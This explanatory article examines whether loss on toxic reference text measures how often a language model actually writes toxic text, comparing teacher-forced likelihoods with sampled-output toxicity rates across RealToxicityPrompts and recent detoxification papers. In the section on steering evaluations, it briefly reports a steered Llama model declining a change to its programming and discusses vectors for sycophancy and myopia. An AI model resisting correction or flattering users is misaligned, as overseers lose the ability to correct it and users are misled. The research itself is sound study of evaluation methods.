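# Does Loss on Toxic Text Measure Whether a Language Model Has Stopped Producing It?

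## The two ways of testing a model for toxicity

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each possible piece of text comes next. Repeating this step produces sentences and whole documents. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, mostly from the web, that include insults, slurs and threats. The models can therefore produce such text too, even after a polite opening. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five models tens of thousands of harmless half-sentences from the web. Depending on the model, 44 to 60 per cent of these openings led to at least one toxic continuation within 25 attempts.

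Researchers have tried many ways of making models less toxic, and they commonly use two tests to compare the edited model with the original. In one, they take toxic passages that people have already written and measure how improbable those passages are under each model. In the other, which draws on the same probabilities, they let each model write and count how often the result is toxic.

### Tokens and next-token probabilities

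A language model handles text in pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word splits into several, in the extreme case into single characters or bytes (notes for *COMS 4705*, a Columbia University course on language processing). The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes one model that DeepMind researchers tried to detoxify, which had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

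Given some text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Every token then has a positive probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, which make up the next-token distribution.

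For a longer continuation the probabilities multiply. Write *x* for the prompt, the text that the model starts from, and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ for the tokens of the continuation. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

Each factor depends on the tokens before it, which can come from an existing text or from the model's own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, complain that discussions of language models often conflate these two cases. The two toxicity tests differ in the same way. Measuring loss on toxic text uses earlier tokens from an existing text, while checking what the model generates uses earlier tokens the model produced itself.

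### Loss on a text fixed in advance

One way to test a model is to take a prompt and an existing reference continuation, usually written by a person, and record the probability the model gives to each token of the continuation. At every step the model receives the reference text so far, regardless of what it would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing, a term that comes from training. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) note in *Soft Teacher Forcing* that it is the implicit standard for training today's language models. The model processes the whole text at once, with a mask that keeps each prediction from drawing on later tokens. Testing uses the same computation but doesn't change the model's weights, its adjustable internal numbers.

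The loss, or cross-entropy, condenses these probabilities into one figure:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A token with probability 1 has a loss of 0 nats, a token with probability one half has a loss of 0.69, and each further tenfold drop in probability adds 2.30. Some authors, including Fahes and colleagues, write the loss as a sum. Dividing that sum by *n* makes texts of different lengths comparable, since a long text has a tiny total probability under any model.

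Suppose the prompt is "In my opinion you" and the reference continuation is "are an idiot", with one token per word. If the original model gives "are" a probability of 0.5, "an" after "are" 0.2, and "idiot" after "are an" 0.01, the losses on the three tokens are 0.69, 1.61 and 4.61 nats. They add up to 6.91 nats, so the average loss is 2.30 nats per token. The probability of the whole continuation is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01, or one in a thousand.

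Many papers report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 10, meaning that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide to a widely used software library, warns that perplexity depends on how the text is divided into tokens. It also depends on how much text precedes each token. The guide tests GPT-2 Large twice on the same articles and gets a perplexity of 19.44 when it cuts them into separate blocks, but 16.44 when the blocks overlap and most tokens have more text before them, a difference of 0.17 nats in loss. A comparison between an original and an edited model therefore needs to use the same tokens and the same context for both.

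Ordinary training aims for a low loss, because a good model gives real text a high probability, but the goal on toxic references is a high loss. Suppose an edit halves each of the three probabilities in the example. The whole insult becomes eight times less likely, the loss rises from 2.30 to 3.00 nats, and the perplexity doubles to 20. A rise in toxic loss, the loss on toxic references, means that the model gives those references a lower likelihood, so researchers who claim on this evidence to have suppressed toxicity are claiming that toxic loss has risen.

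*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) builds this sign into a formal definition. It defines a behaviour as a distribution of texts on which the model's loss is below some threshold *K*. Removing the behaviour means editing the model so that its loss on those texts exceeds *K*, without raising its loss on any behaviour that doesn't overlap with it. The second condition is needed because wrecking the model would also raise its loss on toxic text. Researchers check for such damage by measuring benign loss, the loss on ordinary text. One method in the paper includes both conditions in its training objective, the loss on general text minus a multiple of the loss on toxic text. Minimising this difference pushes the toxic loss up and holds the general loss down.

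### Letting the model write

In free generation there is no reference. The model computes a next-token distribution, a decoding rule picks one token from it, that token is added to the text, and the process repeats. Even a model that predicts a given reference very well will soon deviate from it. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that with a 1 per cent chance of deviating at each token, the chance of deviating within 200 tokens is more than 86 per cent. After that, the model is continuing a text that the reference does not contain, and the teacher-forced probabilities give no direct information about what comes next.

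The simplest decoding rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. It gives the same output every time, and Jurafsky and Martin note that its output tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so "that" would follow "So long and thanks for" about 8 times in 100. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) traces the incoherence of text from plain sampling to the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of tokens are each improbable but together come up too often.

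Three adjustments can make sampling pick unlikely tokens less often. Temperature sampling divides every logit by a number *T* before the softmax. A *T* below 1 sharpens the distribution and a *T* above 1 flattens it. As *T* approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, so it keeps more tokens when the distribution is flat and fewer when it is peaked. Top-k and top-p sampling both set the probabilities of the excluded tokens to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1.

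The table applies these rules to the four-word example. The temperature rows come from Jurafsky and Martin, and the others follow from the definitions.

| Decoding rule | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (*T* = 1) | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| *T* = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| *T* = 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Top-k, *k* = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
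| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers normally compute loss from the distribution in the first row. If the word "that" were a slur, its loss would be a moderate 2.5 nats, but top-p sampling with *p* = 0.9 would never produce it. This setting is common in toxicity research. Gehman and colleagues used it to generate continuations of up to 20 tokens. Welbl and colleagues kept the same value of *p* but found 20 tokens rather short, because such a fragment may give too little context to judge and a hard stop can cut the last word down to something that looks like a swearword.

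### What counts as toxic

The next step is to decide which outputs are toxic. Welbl and colleagues hold that human judgement has to be the final standard, because what matters is the effect on people. But a study may produce millions of outputs, so most researchers use a classifier, a separate model that gives each text a score between 0 and 1. The toxicity rate is the share of a model's outputs, sampled with stated prompts and settings, that a human rater judges toxic or a classifier scores above some threshold, often 0.5.

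For years the usual classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. The field adopted its definition of a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the people who labelled the training data used a looser rule, under which a comment was toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away.

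Researchers disagree about what a score of 0.7 means. Gehman and colleagues treat the scores as calibrated, so that 0.7 is a 70 per cent probability that the text is toxic. Welbl and colleagues agree, and add that a text scoring 0.7 is more clearly toxic than one scoring 0.5, but not more severely toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real body of text, and that the scores therefore match neither the prevalence of toxicity nor its severity. Hartmann and colleagues seem right on that point. A toxicity rate can still be used to compare two models under the same threshold and classifier version, but it is a poor estimate of how much toxic text people will encounter.

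Classifiers also make mistakes, and they make more on machine-written text. When Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective's scores by hand, they agreed with it on 88 per cent of 100 web documents and 80 per cent of 100 GPT-2 outputs. Perspective was trained on comments from news sites and Wikipedia, and was not built to score language-model output. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Detoxify, the most used open alternative and the classifier in Li and colleagues' experiments, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it applies much the same definition of toxicity. Newer "guard" models such as Llama Guard use whatever definition the prompt's writer gives them.

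Any toxicity classifier measures only some of the harm a model can do. Rudeness depends on who is speaking to whom, but Perspective scores text without that context. Hate speech overlaps with toxicity but is distinct from it, since it targets people for characteristics such as race or religion and can be polite in tone. Welbl and colleagues also point to stereotypes and to statistical biases that appear only across many outputs, each unobjectionable on its own.

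### The interventions under test

The edits that these tests have to judge act at different points in a model's life.

- Filtering training data removes toxic documents before training starts. The strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried left 22 per cent of the documents.
- Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, either on non-toxic text, as Gehman and colleagues did, or with an objective that pushes toxic loss up.
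- Removing internal connections cuts links between a model's components, in the hope of disabling the ones that toxic output relies on. Li and colleagues cut 12 of the 11,611 links in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model.
- Steering activations shifts the model's internal state during generation. A method known as PPLM does this with the help of a small toxicity classifier that reads that state.
- Blocking words sets the probability of every word on a list of slurs and profanities to zero.

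Some developers also filter finished outputs. Welbl and colleagues had the model produce up to four continuations, stopping at the first that a classifier scored as almost certainly harmless. If none qualified, they kept the one with the lowest toxicity score.

Under output filtering and word blocking, toxic loss is a poor guide to the toxicity rate. A filter on finished outputs lowers the toxicity rate but leaves toxic loss unchanged, because it changes no next-token probability. Blocking a word sets its probability to zero, which makes the loss infinite on any reference text that contains it, even if the model still produces insults in other words. The remaining methods mostly shift probabilities by finite amounts, and for them researchers can't tell from the definitions alone when a rise in toxic loss means a fall in the toxicity rate. Toxic loss is an average over particular texts that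 somebody chose, while the toxicity rate estimates the total probability of every output that the classifier would flag.

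## The case for measuring loss on toxic text

Teacher forcing gives the exact probability that a model will write a single passage when it samples at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. This is true even though the test can look artificial, because the model receives words it might never have chosen.

### An exact probability for one passage

To write "are an idiot" by plain sampling, a model has to draw "are", then "an" after "are", then "idiot" after "are an". The chance of all three draws is the product of three conditional probabilities. Teacher forcing records the same three numbers, because at each step the text so far is identical in both cases. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for passages of any length. For a reference continuation of *n* tokens with average loss *L*,

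$$p(y \mid x) = e^{-nL}.$$

For "are an idiot", this gives back the one in a thousand calculated earlier.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) checked this against real samples in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. They study how often models reproduce passages from their training data, which requires the same calculation. If a passage has probability *p* in one attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 250 Wikipedia passages, they computed *p* by teacher forcing with Pythia 6.9B, an open model, then had the model write 1,000 continuations of each passage's opening. The predicted chances of seeing each passage matched the observed ones.

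The method also works for other decoding settings, as long as the researcher applies the temperature and removes any excluded tokens before reading off each probability. A reference that contains even one excluded token then has probability zero, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out.

Greedy decoding is a much poorer guide to what a model may write. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, the greedy output matches a training passage for 36 tokens and then departs from it, because the passage's next token is only the second most probable. Greedy decoding will therefore never produce the passage, but sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produces it 16 per cent of the time. If the passage were a threat, a test with greedy decoding would miss it.

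### Cost, repeatability and training

One pass through the model gives the probability of a whole reference. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* notes that this takes less time than generating one continuation, because the computer can process all the tokens together instead of one after another. A sampling test multiplies the computation by the number of samples. The pass also gives a probability for each token, so researchers can move the boundary between prompt and reference without running the model again.

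Computing the loss does not require sampling text from the model, so two laboratories that use the same model, references and context should get the same result, apart from small rounding differences. The choice of references is still a source of uncertainty.

The test also doesn't need a toxicity classifier once the references exist. Someone has to decide that the references are toxic, and Li and colleagues did this with Perspective, taking posts from the forum 4chan that scored above 0.9. But that decision is made once, before the comparison, and applies equally to the original and the edited model. People can read a few hundred references and remove any that were misclassified. In a generation test, the classifier has to score every new output, and it may make different errors on the edited model's outputs if that model writes in a different style.

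Loss is also differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly with the model's weights, so a researcher can calculate how a small change to each weight would raise or lower it. Sampling text doesn't allow this calculation directly, because picking a token at random is a discrete step. Li and colleagues used the differentiability of loss to choose which 12 links to cut in GPT-2 Small. There were too many possible sets of 12 links to test each one by sampling text. Instead, they gave each link a number between 0 and 1, where 1 kept the link and 0 cut it, and adjusted all the numbers together to minimise the general loss minus 0.2 times the toxic loss. A penalty on cuts, which grew during training, kept the number of cuts small. At the end they rounded each link's number to 0 or 1.

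### Outputs too rare to sample

Suppose a model produces no toxic text in *n* independent samples. If its true toxicity rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants and warns against concluding that a treatment doesn't cause a harm just because no one in the trial had it.

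Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests of AI models. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still have a true rate of up to 0.57 per cent, and with 2,100 prompts the limit falls to 0.14 per cent. The same calculation gives 11 per cent for the 25 continuations per prompt that Gehman and colleagues sampled. The table, from Kaur, shows how often a model with a given true rate would pass without a single harmful output.

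| True rate | 520 samples | 2,100 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Sampling works well in the top row, where Kaur stresses that a clean result is strong evidence of safety, but it is nearly worthless further down the table. Test prompts that share a template weaken it further, because their outputs aren't independent, so the effective sample is smaller than it looks.

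Teacher forcing can measure probabilities too small for sampling to detect. A researcher would need about three million samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million insult once. One forward pass gives its probability as a total loss of 13.8 nats. If an edit makes the insult a thousand times rarer, the total rises to 20.7 nats, while a sampling test of practical size would find nothing before or after the edit. Sampling also rarely reproduces a long passage, even when each token is likely. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the average loss is only 0.11 nats per token, yet the model will write the whole passage about once in 200 attempts.

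Rare outputs matter when many people use a model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a one-in-a-million failure will occur about once a day in a service that handles a million requests daily. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

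Those experiments concern help with harmful tasks, which is probably rarer than rude language from a model with no safety training. They still show how text probabilities can extend a sampling test. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average weight over all samples, with harmless outputs counted as zero, estimates the original model's rate of harmful output. With 500 samples, they can estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method also needs a classifier to judge the outputs, so it combines both kinds of test.

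In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful continuations of a prompt and add up their exact probabilities. The model's true rate of harmful output for that prompt is at least this sum, provided no continuation in it is the beginning of another. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, they found a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million after generating 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens produced no harmful output and could only place the rate between zero and 5.2 per cent.

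### Removal of a behaviour defined by loss

If the aim is to make toxic text improbable, including text that would almost never turn up in a test, it makes sense to define success in terms of loss. The definition of behaviour removal by Li and colleagues does so. Write *M* for the original model, *M*\* for the edited one, *D* for a distribution of toxic texts and ℒ(*M*, *D*) for the model's loss on it. An edit succeeds if, for the chosen threshold *K*,

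$$\mathcal{L}(M^*, D) > K$$

and, for every behaviour *D*′ that doesn't overlap with *D*,

$$\mathcal{L}(M^*, D') \le \mathcal{L}(M, D').$$

Li and colleagues seek high loss on toxic text (the first condition, which they call efficacy), subject to preserving loss on other text (the second, which they call specificity). They measure overlap by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those with no text in common. The specificity condition applies only where the distance is 1.

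One advantage of this definition is that it doesn't depend on the decoding rule. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control what temperature users choose. The model's underlying probabilities are the same at every temperature, but a developer who tests its output at only one may know little about its output at the others.

Researchers can check the conditions only approximately. Nobody can list every harmless behaviour, so Li and colleagues trained on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text as a stand-in. Some of that text is itself toxic, as they acknowledge, so keeping its loss low works slightly against the first condition. They then measured loss on held-out web text, both on its own and following a toxic passage, because an edit might make a model incoherent only after toxic text. To test efficacy, they measured loss on held-out 4chan posts, with special attention to those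 on which the original model's loss was below 5. They also used Detoxify to score the models' own completions of toxic prompts, and the scores did not always match the loss results.

### Steering and paired continuations

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argue for using likelihoods to judge activation steering. They set four requirements for a good evaluation:

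1. It should take place in an open-ended setting. Steering towards corrigibility, a willingness to let people change the model, made Llama 2 7B Chat accept a change to its programming when the prompt offered two lettered answers. Without the letters, the steered model declined.
2. It should take account of the model's confidence in the tokens it samples, as well as the text that results.
3. It should allow comparisons between behaviours. Researchers can count words such as "bride" to test whether a model talks about weddings, but truthfulness has no vocabulary of its own.
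4. It should compare the steered model with the unsteered one, which may already behave as desired.

Their example for the second requirement is about myopia, a preference for immediate rewards. They instructed the model to be far-sighted while steering it toward myopia, and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. In the sampled reply, the model chose to wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But the prompt ended just before the word that would decide the answer, and the steered model gave the patient word "latter" a probability of only 0.39. The impatient words "immediate" (0.39), "shorter" (0.10) and "short" (0.06) together had more than half of the probability. None of the unsteered model's ten most probable words was impatient.

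The example is a good argument against judging a model by one output. It is a weaker argument against sampling, since ten or twenty replies would very probably have shown the split. The probabilities gave the same information in one pass, but only because the prompt stopped at the word the choice depended on.

Pres and colleagues propose a test that uses whole continuations. Each prompt comes with two, one that matches the target behaviour and one that opposes it. The researchers run both through the steered and unsteered models by teacher forcing and compare the average log-likelihoods. To make the models comparable, they first rescale each model's likelihoods using its least likely matching text and its most likely opposing text. They focus on the cases where the unsteered model's preference for the target behaviour is weakest, which are the matching texts to which it assigns the lowest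 likelihoods and the opposing texts to which it assigns the highest, and report results for the top 25, 50 and 75 per cent of these cases.

They built three datasets, for truthfulness, myopia and corrigibility, each with 50 open-ended prompts and continuations written by GPT-4. They then tested two steering methods on Llama 2 7B Chat. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) shifts the output of selected attention heads, which move information between tokens, in a direction associated with truthful answers. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) takes the average difference in the model's internal state between prompts with desired and undesired answers, and adds it while the model runs. The table gives the average change in likelihood, first for matching texts, where it should ideally be positive, and then for opposing texts, where it should ideally be negative.

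| Steered towards | Method | Matching, 25% | Matching, 50% | Matching, 75% | Opposing, 25% | Opposing, 50% | Opposing, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truthfulness | ITI | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| less hallucination | CAA | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| hallucination | CAA | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| sycophancy | CAA | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.003 |
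| corrigibility | CAA | −0.01 | −0.001 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.003 |
| myopia | CAA | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

ITI clearly worked in both directions. CAA against hallucination (inventing false statements) worked mainly by making false texts less likely. The sycophancy vector, which pushes a model to flatter its user, had almost no effect on the truthful and false test sentences. Pres and colleagues conclude that some interventions are less effective than earlier studies had reported. But with only 50 prompts, the 25 per cent figures are based on about a dozen texts of each kind, and the table gives no margins of error, so differences of 0.01 mean little.

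The myopia row matters most for toxicity. Steering lowered the likelihood of patient continuations, as intended, but also that of impatient ones. Someone who looked only at the patient continuations would have seen a fall of 0.05 and called the intervention a success. A study that reports only a rise in toxic loss could lead to the same mistake. Pres and colleagues mention toxicity as a case where lowering the likelihood of bad text matters more than raising that of good text. This is reasonable, but the paired good text is still needed as a control. It is a closer control than general benign loss because both continuations answer the same prompt.

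Pres and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their test. It doesn't cover the whole next-token distribution, so it can miss a case in which only the most probable token shows the desired behaviour. It also only partly meets their first requirement, because Llama might never write the way GPT-4 does. They consider this less serious because they compare likelihoods before and after steering. But that comparison helps only if steering changes the likelihood of GPT-4's sentences in much the same way as it changes the likelihood of Llama's own.

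### What the references must stand for

The same condition applies to toxic loss in general. Teacher forcing gives the exact probability of each reference continuation, but a model can be toxic in many other words. Adding up the probabilities of known toxic continuations, as Nazeri and colleagues do, therefore gives a minimum for the toxicity rate but no maximum. A low total doesn't prove that the model is rarely toxic, which is what researchers want to conclude after an edit.

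The probability of a single reference text can leave out much of a model's chance of producing nearly identical text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave Llama 1 13B an opening from *The Great Gatsby*. The model had a probability of 0.143 of continuing exactly as the novel does. Including two slightly different versions of the passage raised the total to 0.358. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had the same problem with dangerous instructions. They could compute the probability of one specific answer in a single pass, but this left out the same answer with its words in another order. To estimate how often a model would give any useful answer, they returned to repeated sampling, on a smaller scale because of the compute required.

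Insults vary far more than copies of a novel. To treat a rise in loss on toxic text as evidence of a less toxic model, researchers have to assume that an edit which makes the reference texts less likely also makes insults outside the reference set less likely, rather than shifting probability to them.

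## The case for scoring what the model writes

Sampling the model's own outputs makes this assumption unnecessary. If an edit shifts probability from the reference insults to other insults, the edited model will write those instead, and a classifier can flag them. Suppose a researcher draws *m* independent outputs for a prompt and the classifier flags *k* of them. Then *k*/*m*, the toxicity rate for that prompt, is an unbiased estimate of *p*, the total probability of all such outputs. Its standard error is

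$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}},$$

which comes to about 0.7 percentage points for a true rate of 5 per cent and 1,000 outputs. The researcher doesn't have to guess in advance what form the toxicity will take. Even after Gehman and colleagues blocked a list of swearwords, 81 per cent of toxic prompts still led GPT-2 to at least one toxic output in 25.

The main argument for testing outputs is that an insult harms people only once the model writes it and someone reads it. What people read depends not only on the model's weights but also on what a product adds to them, which is usually a system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before the conversation), a decoding rule and sometimes a filter on finished outputs. Teacher forcing doesn't account for the filter, but a sampling test can include all three and so measure toxicity under the settings the model will run with.

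The argument is stronger still for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For such a model, the probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is a sum over every chain of reasoning *r* that could come first:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r).$$

When a model reasons before it answers, the exact probability of an answer is a sum over all possible chains of reasoning, and there are far too many to add up. A single forward pass gives only the probability after one particular chain. In a sampling test, the researcher lets the model reason and scores the answer as usual.

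Sampling also requires nothing from the model except text, so Gehman and colleagues could test GPT-3 through OpenAI's online service and compare it with models that divide text into tokens differently.

### RealToxicityPrompts

The standard test of this kind is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they drew 25,000 from each quarter of the 0-to-1 scale, for 100,000 in all. They then cut each sentence in two and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt.

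About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic on their own, scoring at least 0.5, and 77,000 are not. But half of the original sentences scored above 0.5, so more than 25,000 of the "non-toxic" prompts must be openings of toxic sentences. Some end just before the offensive word, as in "full of". The results on non-toxic prompts therefore show that a harmless opening can lead to toxic text, but they overstate how often this would happen with random openings from the web.

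For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, using top-p sampling with *p* = 0.9. Perspective scores them all, and two figures summarise the scores:

- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. It describes how bad the worst output tends to be.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

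The table gives results for GPT-2 Small before and after further training on non-toxic text, one of the more effective methods in the paper.

| Model | Maximum, toxic prompts | Maximum, non-toxic prompts | Probability, toxic prompts | Probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 after training on non-toxic text | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.23 |

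These numbers are now of historical interest because GPT-2 is a small model without safety training. Later researchers have kept the prompts but often dropped the two summary figures, for a good mathematical reason.

### How "at least one in 25" saturates

If each continuation of a prompt has probability *p* of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵. This chance rises steeply as *p* increases from zero, then flattens out.

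| Toxic share of single outputs | Chance of at least one in 25 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 20% | 99.6% |

The toxicity probability hardly falls when a very toxic model improves a lot. An edit that halves the toxicity rate from 20 to 10 per cent lowers the probability by only 7 points, while one that halves the rate from 2 to 1 per cent lowers it by 17 points.

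The formula can also roughly convert the GPT-2 results into rates for single outputs. If every toxic prompt had the same *p*, a toxicity probability of 0.88 would mean that 8 per cent of single outputs were toxic, and 0.59 would mean 3.5 per cent. The further training would then have cut toxic output by more than half, although the published figure fell by only a third. But prompts differ, and the average rate could be much higher. For example, a toxicity probability of 0.48 could come from a model that is toxic 2.6 per cent of the time on every prompt, or from one that is always toxic on 48 per cent of prompts and never on the rest.

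Both summary figures also rise with the number of samples. With no prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 outputs and 0.65 over 100, because a larger sample is more likely to include a very toxic output. This makes one comparison in the paper doubtful. The steering method PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability on toxic prompts, at 0.49, but it took 14 seconds per output against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 samples per prompt from it. If the 0.49 is based on those 10, it should be compared with GPT-2's figure over 10 samples, which could be as low as 0.57 rather than the reported 0.88.

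Checking whether at least one of 25 samples is toxic still makes sense when a single toxic output does serious damage, or when users can regenerate outputs until they get what they want. For judging an edit, the plain toxicity rate is easier to interpret and doesn't change systematically with the number of samples.

### Detoxification papers in 2026

Recent papers mostly report the toxicity rate or the average classifier score. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad et al., 2026) refines activation steering by shifting only the parts of the model's internal state that currently look more like toxic text than harmless text. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu et al., 2026) weakens the directions in the final layer that most affect the probability of toxic tokens. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou et al., 2026) fine-tunes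 the model until a small classifier struggles to tell the model's internal states on toxic text from those on harmless text. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) steers only the attention heads estimated to cause toxicity.

The table gives one headline result from each. The challenge set contains 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that are especially likely to draw out toxic text.

| Source | Model | Prompts and outputs | Classifier | Measure | Original | Edited |
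|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fereidouni and colleagues | Gemma-3 4B | 500 toxic prompts, 10 outputs each | RoBERTa-based | toxicity rate | 6.52% | 0.48% |
| Singh and colleagues | Mistral-7B | challenge set, 20-token outputs | Detoxify | average score | 0.504 | 0.314 |
| Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | challenge set | Perspective | average score | 0.512 | 0.191 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-3-8B | prompts based on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written toxic statements | Detoxify | average score | 0.250 | 0.183 |

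The rows use different models, prompts and classifiers, so they can't be ranked. An average score is also not a toxicity rate. An average of 0.3 could mean that 30 per cent of outputs score 1 and the rest 0, or that every output scores 0.3 and none would count as toxic at the usual threshold.

In the first result, which is the easiest to interpret, 326 of 5,000 outputs were toxic before the edit and 24 (0.48 per cent) were toxic after it. Fereidouni and colleagues tried a range of steering strengths and reported the one that gave the least toxicity on these same prompts while keeping the model's general abilities within set limits. This makes the 0.48 per cent somewhat optimistic, but that choice could hardly explain a fall of more than 90 per cent. An older steering method, with its strength chosen in the same way, still left 176 toxic outputs.

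Singh and colleagues found that the effect of their method depended heavily on the model. The method lowered the average score by 38 per cent on Mistral-7B but by less than 1 per cent on GPT-2 Medium.

All four papers use perplexity, and therefore loss, mainly to check that the edited model still writes or predicts ordinary language well. Fereidouni and colleagues measure it on Wikipedia sentences and accept a rise of at most 5 per cent. Singh and colleagues report that Mistral-7B's perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rises from 7.71 to 9.19, which is a rise in loss of 0.18 nats per token. Researchers need some check like this because a model that writes nonsense can get a very low toxicity score. But loss on benign text can't show whether toxic text has become less likely, and neither of these two papers reports loss on toxic references.

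Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues report that their edit raised GPT-2 Small's perplexity on toxic continuations, written by a steered version of the model, from 18.1 to 70.8. That is a 1.36-nat increase in loss, while perplexity on WikiText hardly changed. They present this as evidence that the edit affects what it was meant to affect, but they still rank competing methods by the toxicity of what the models write.

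### Tests of deployed chat models

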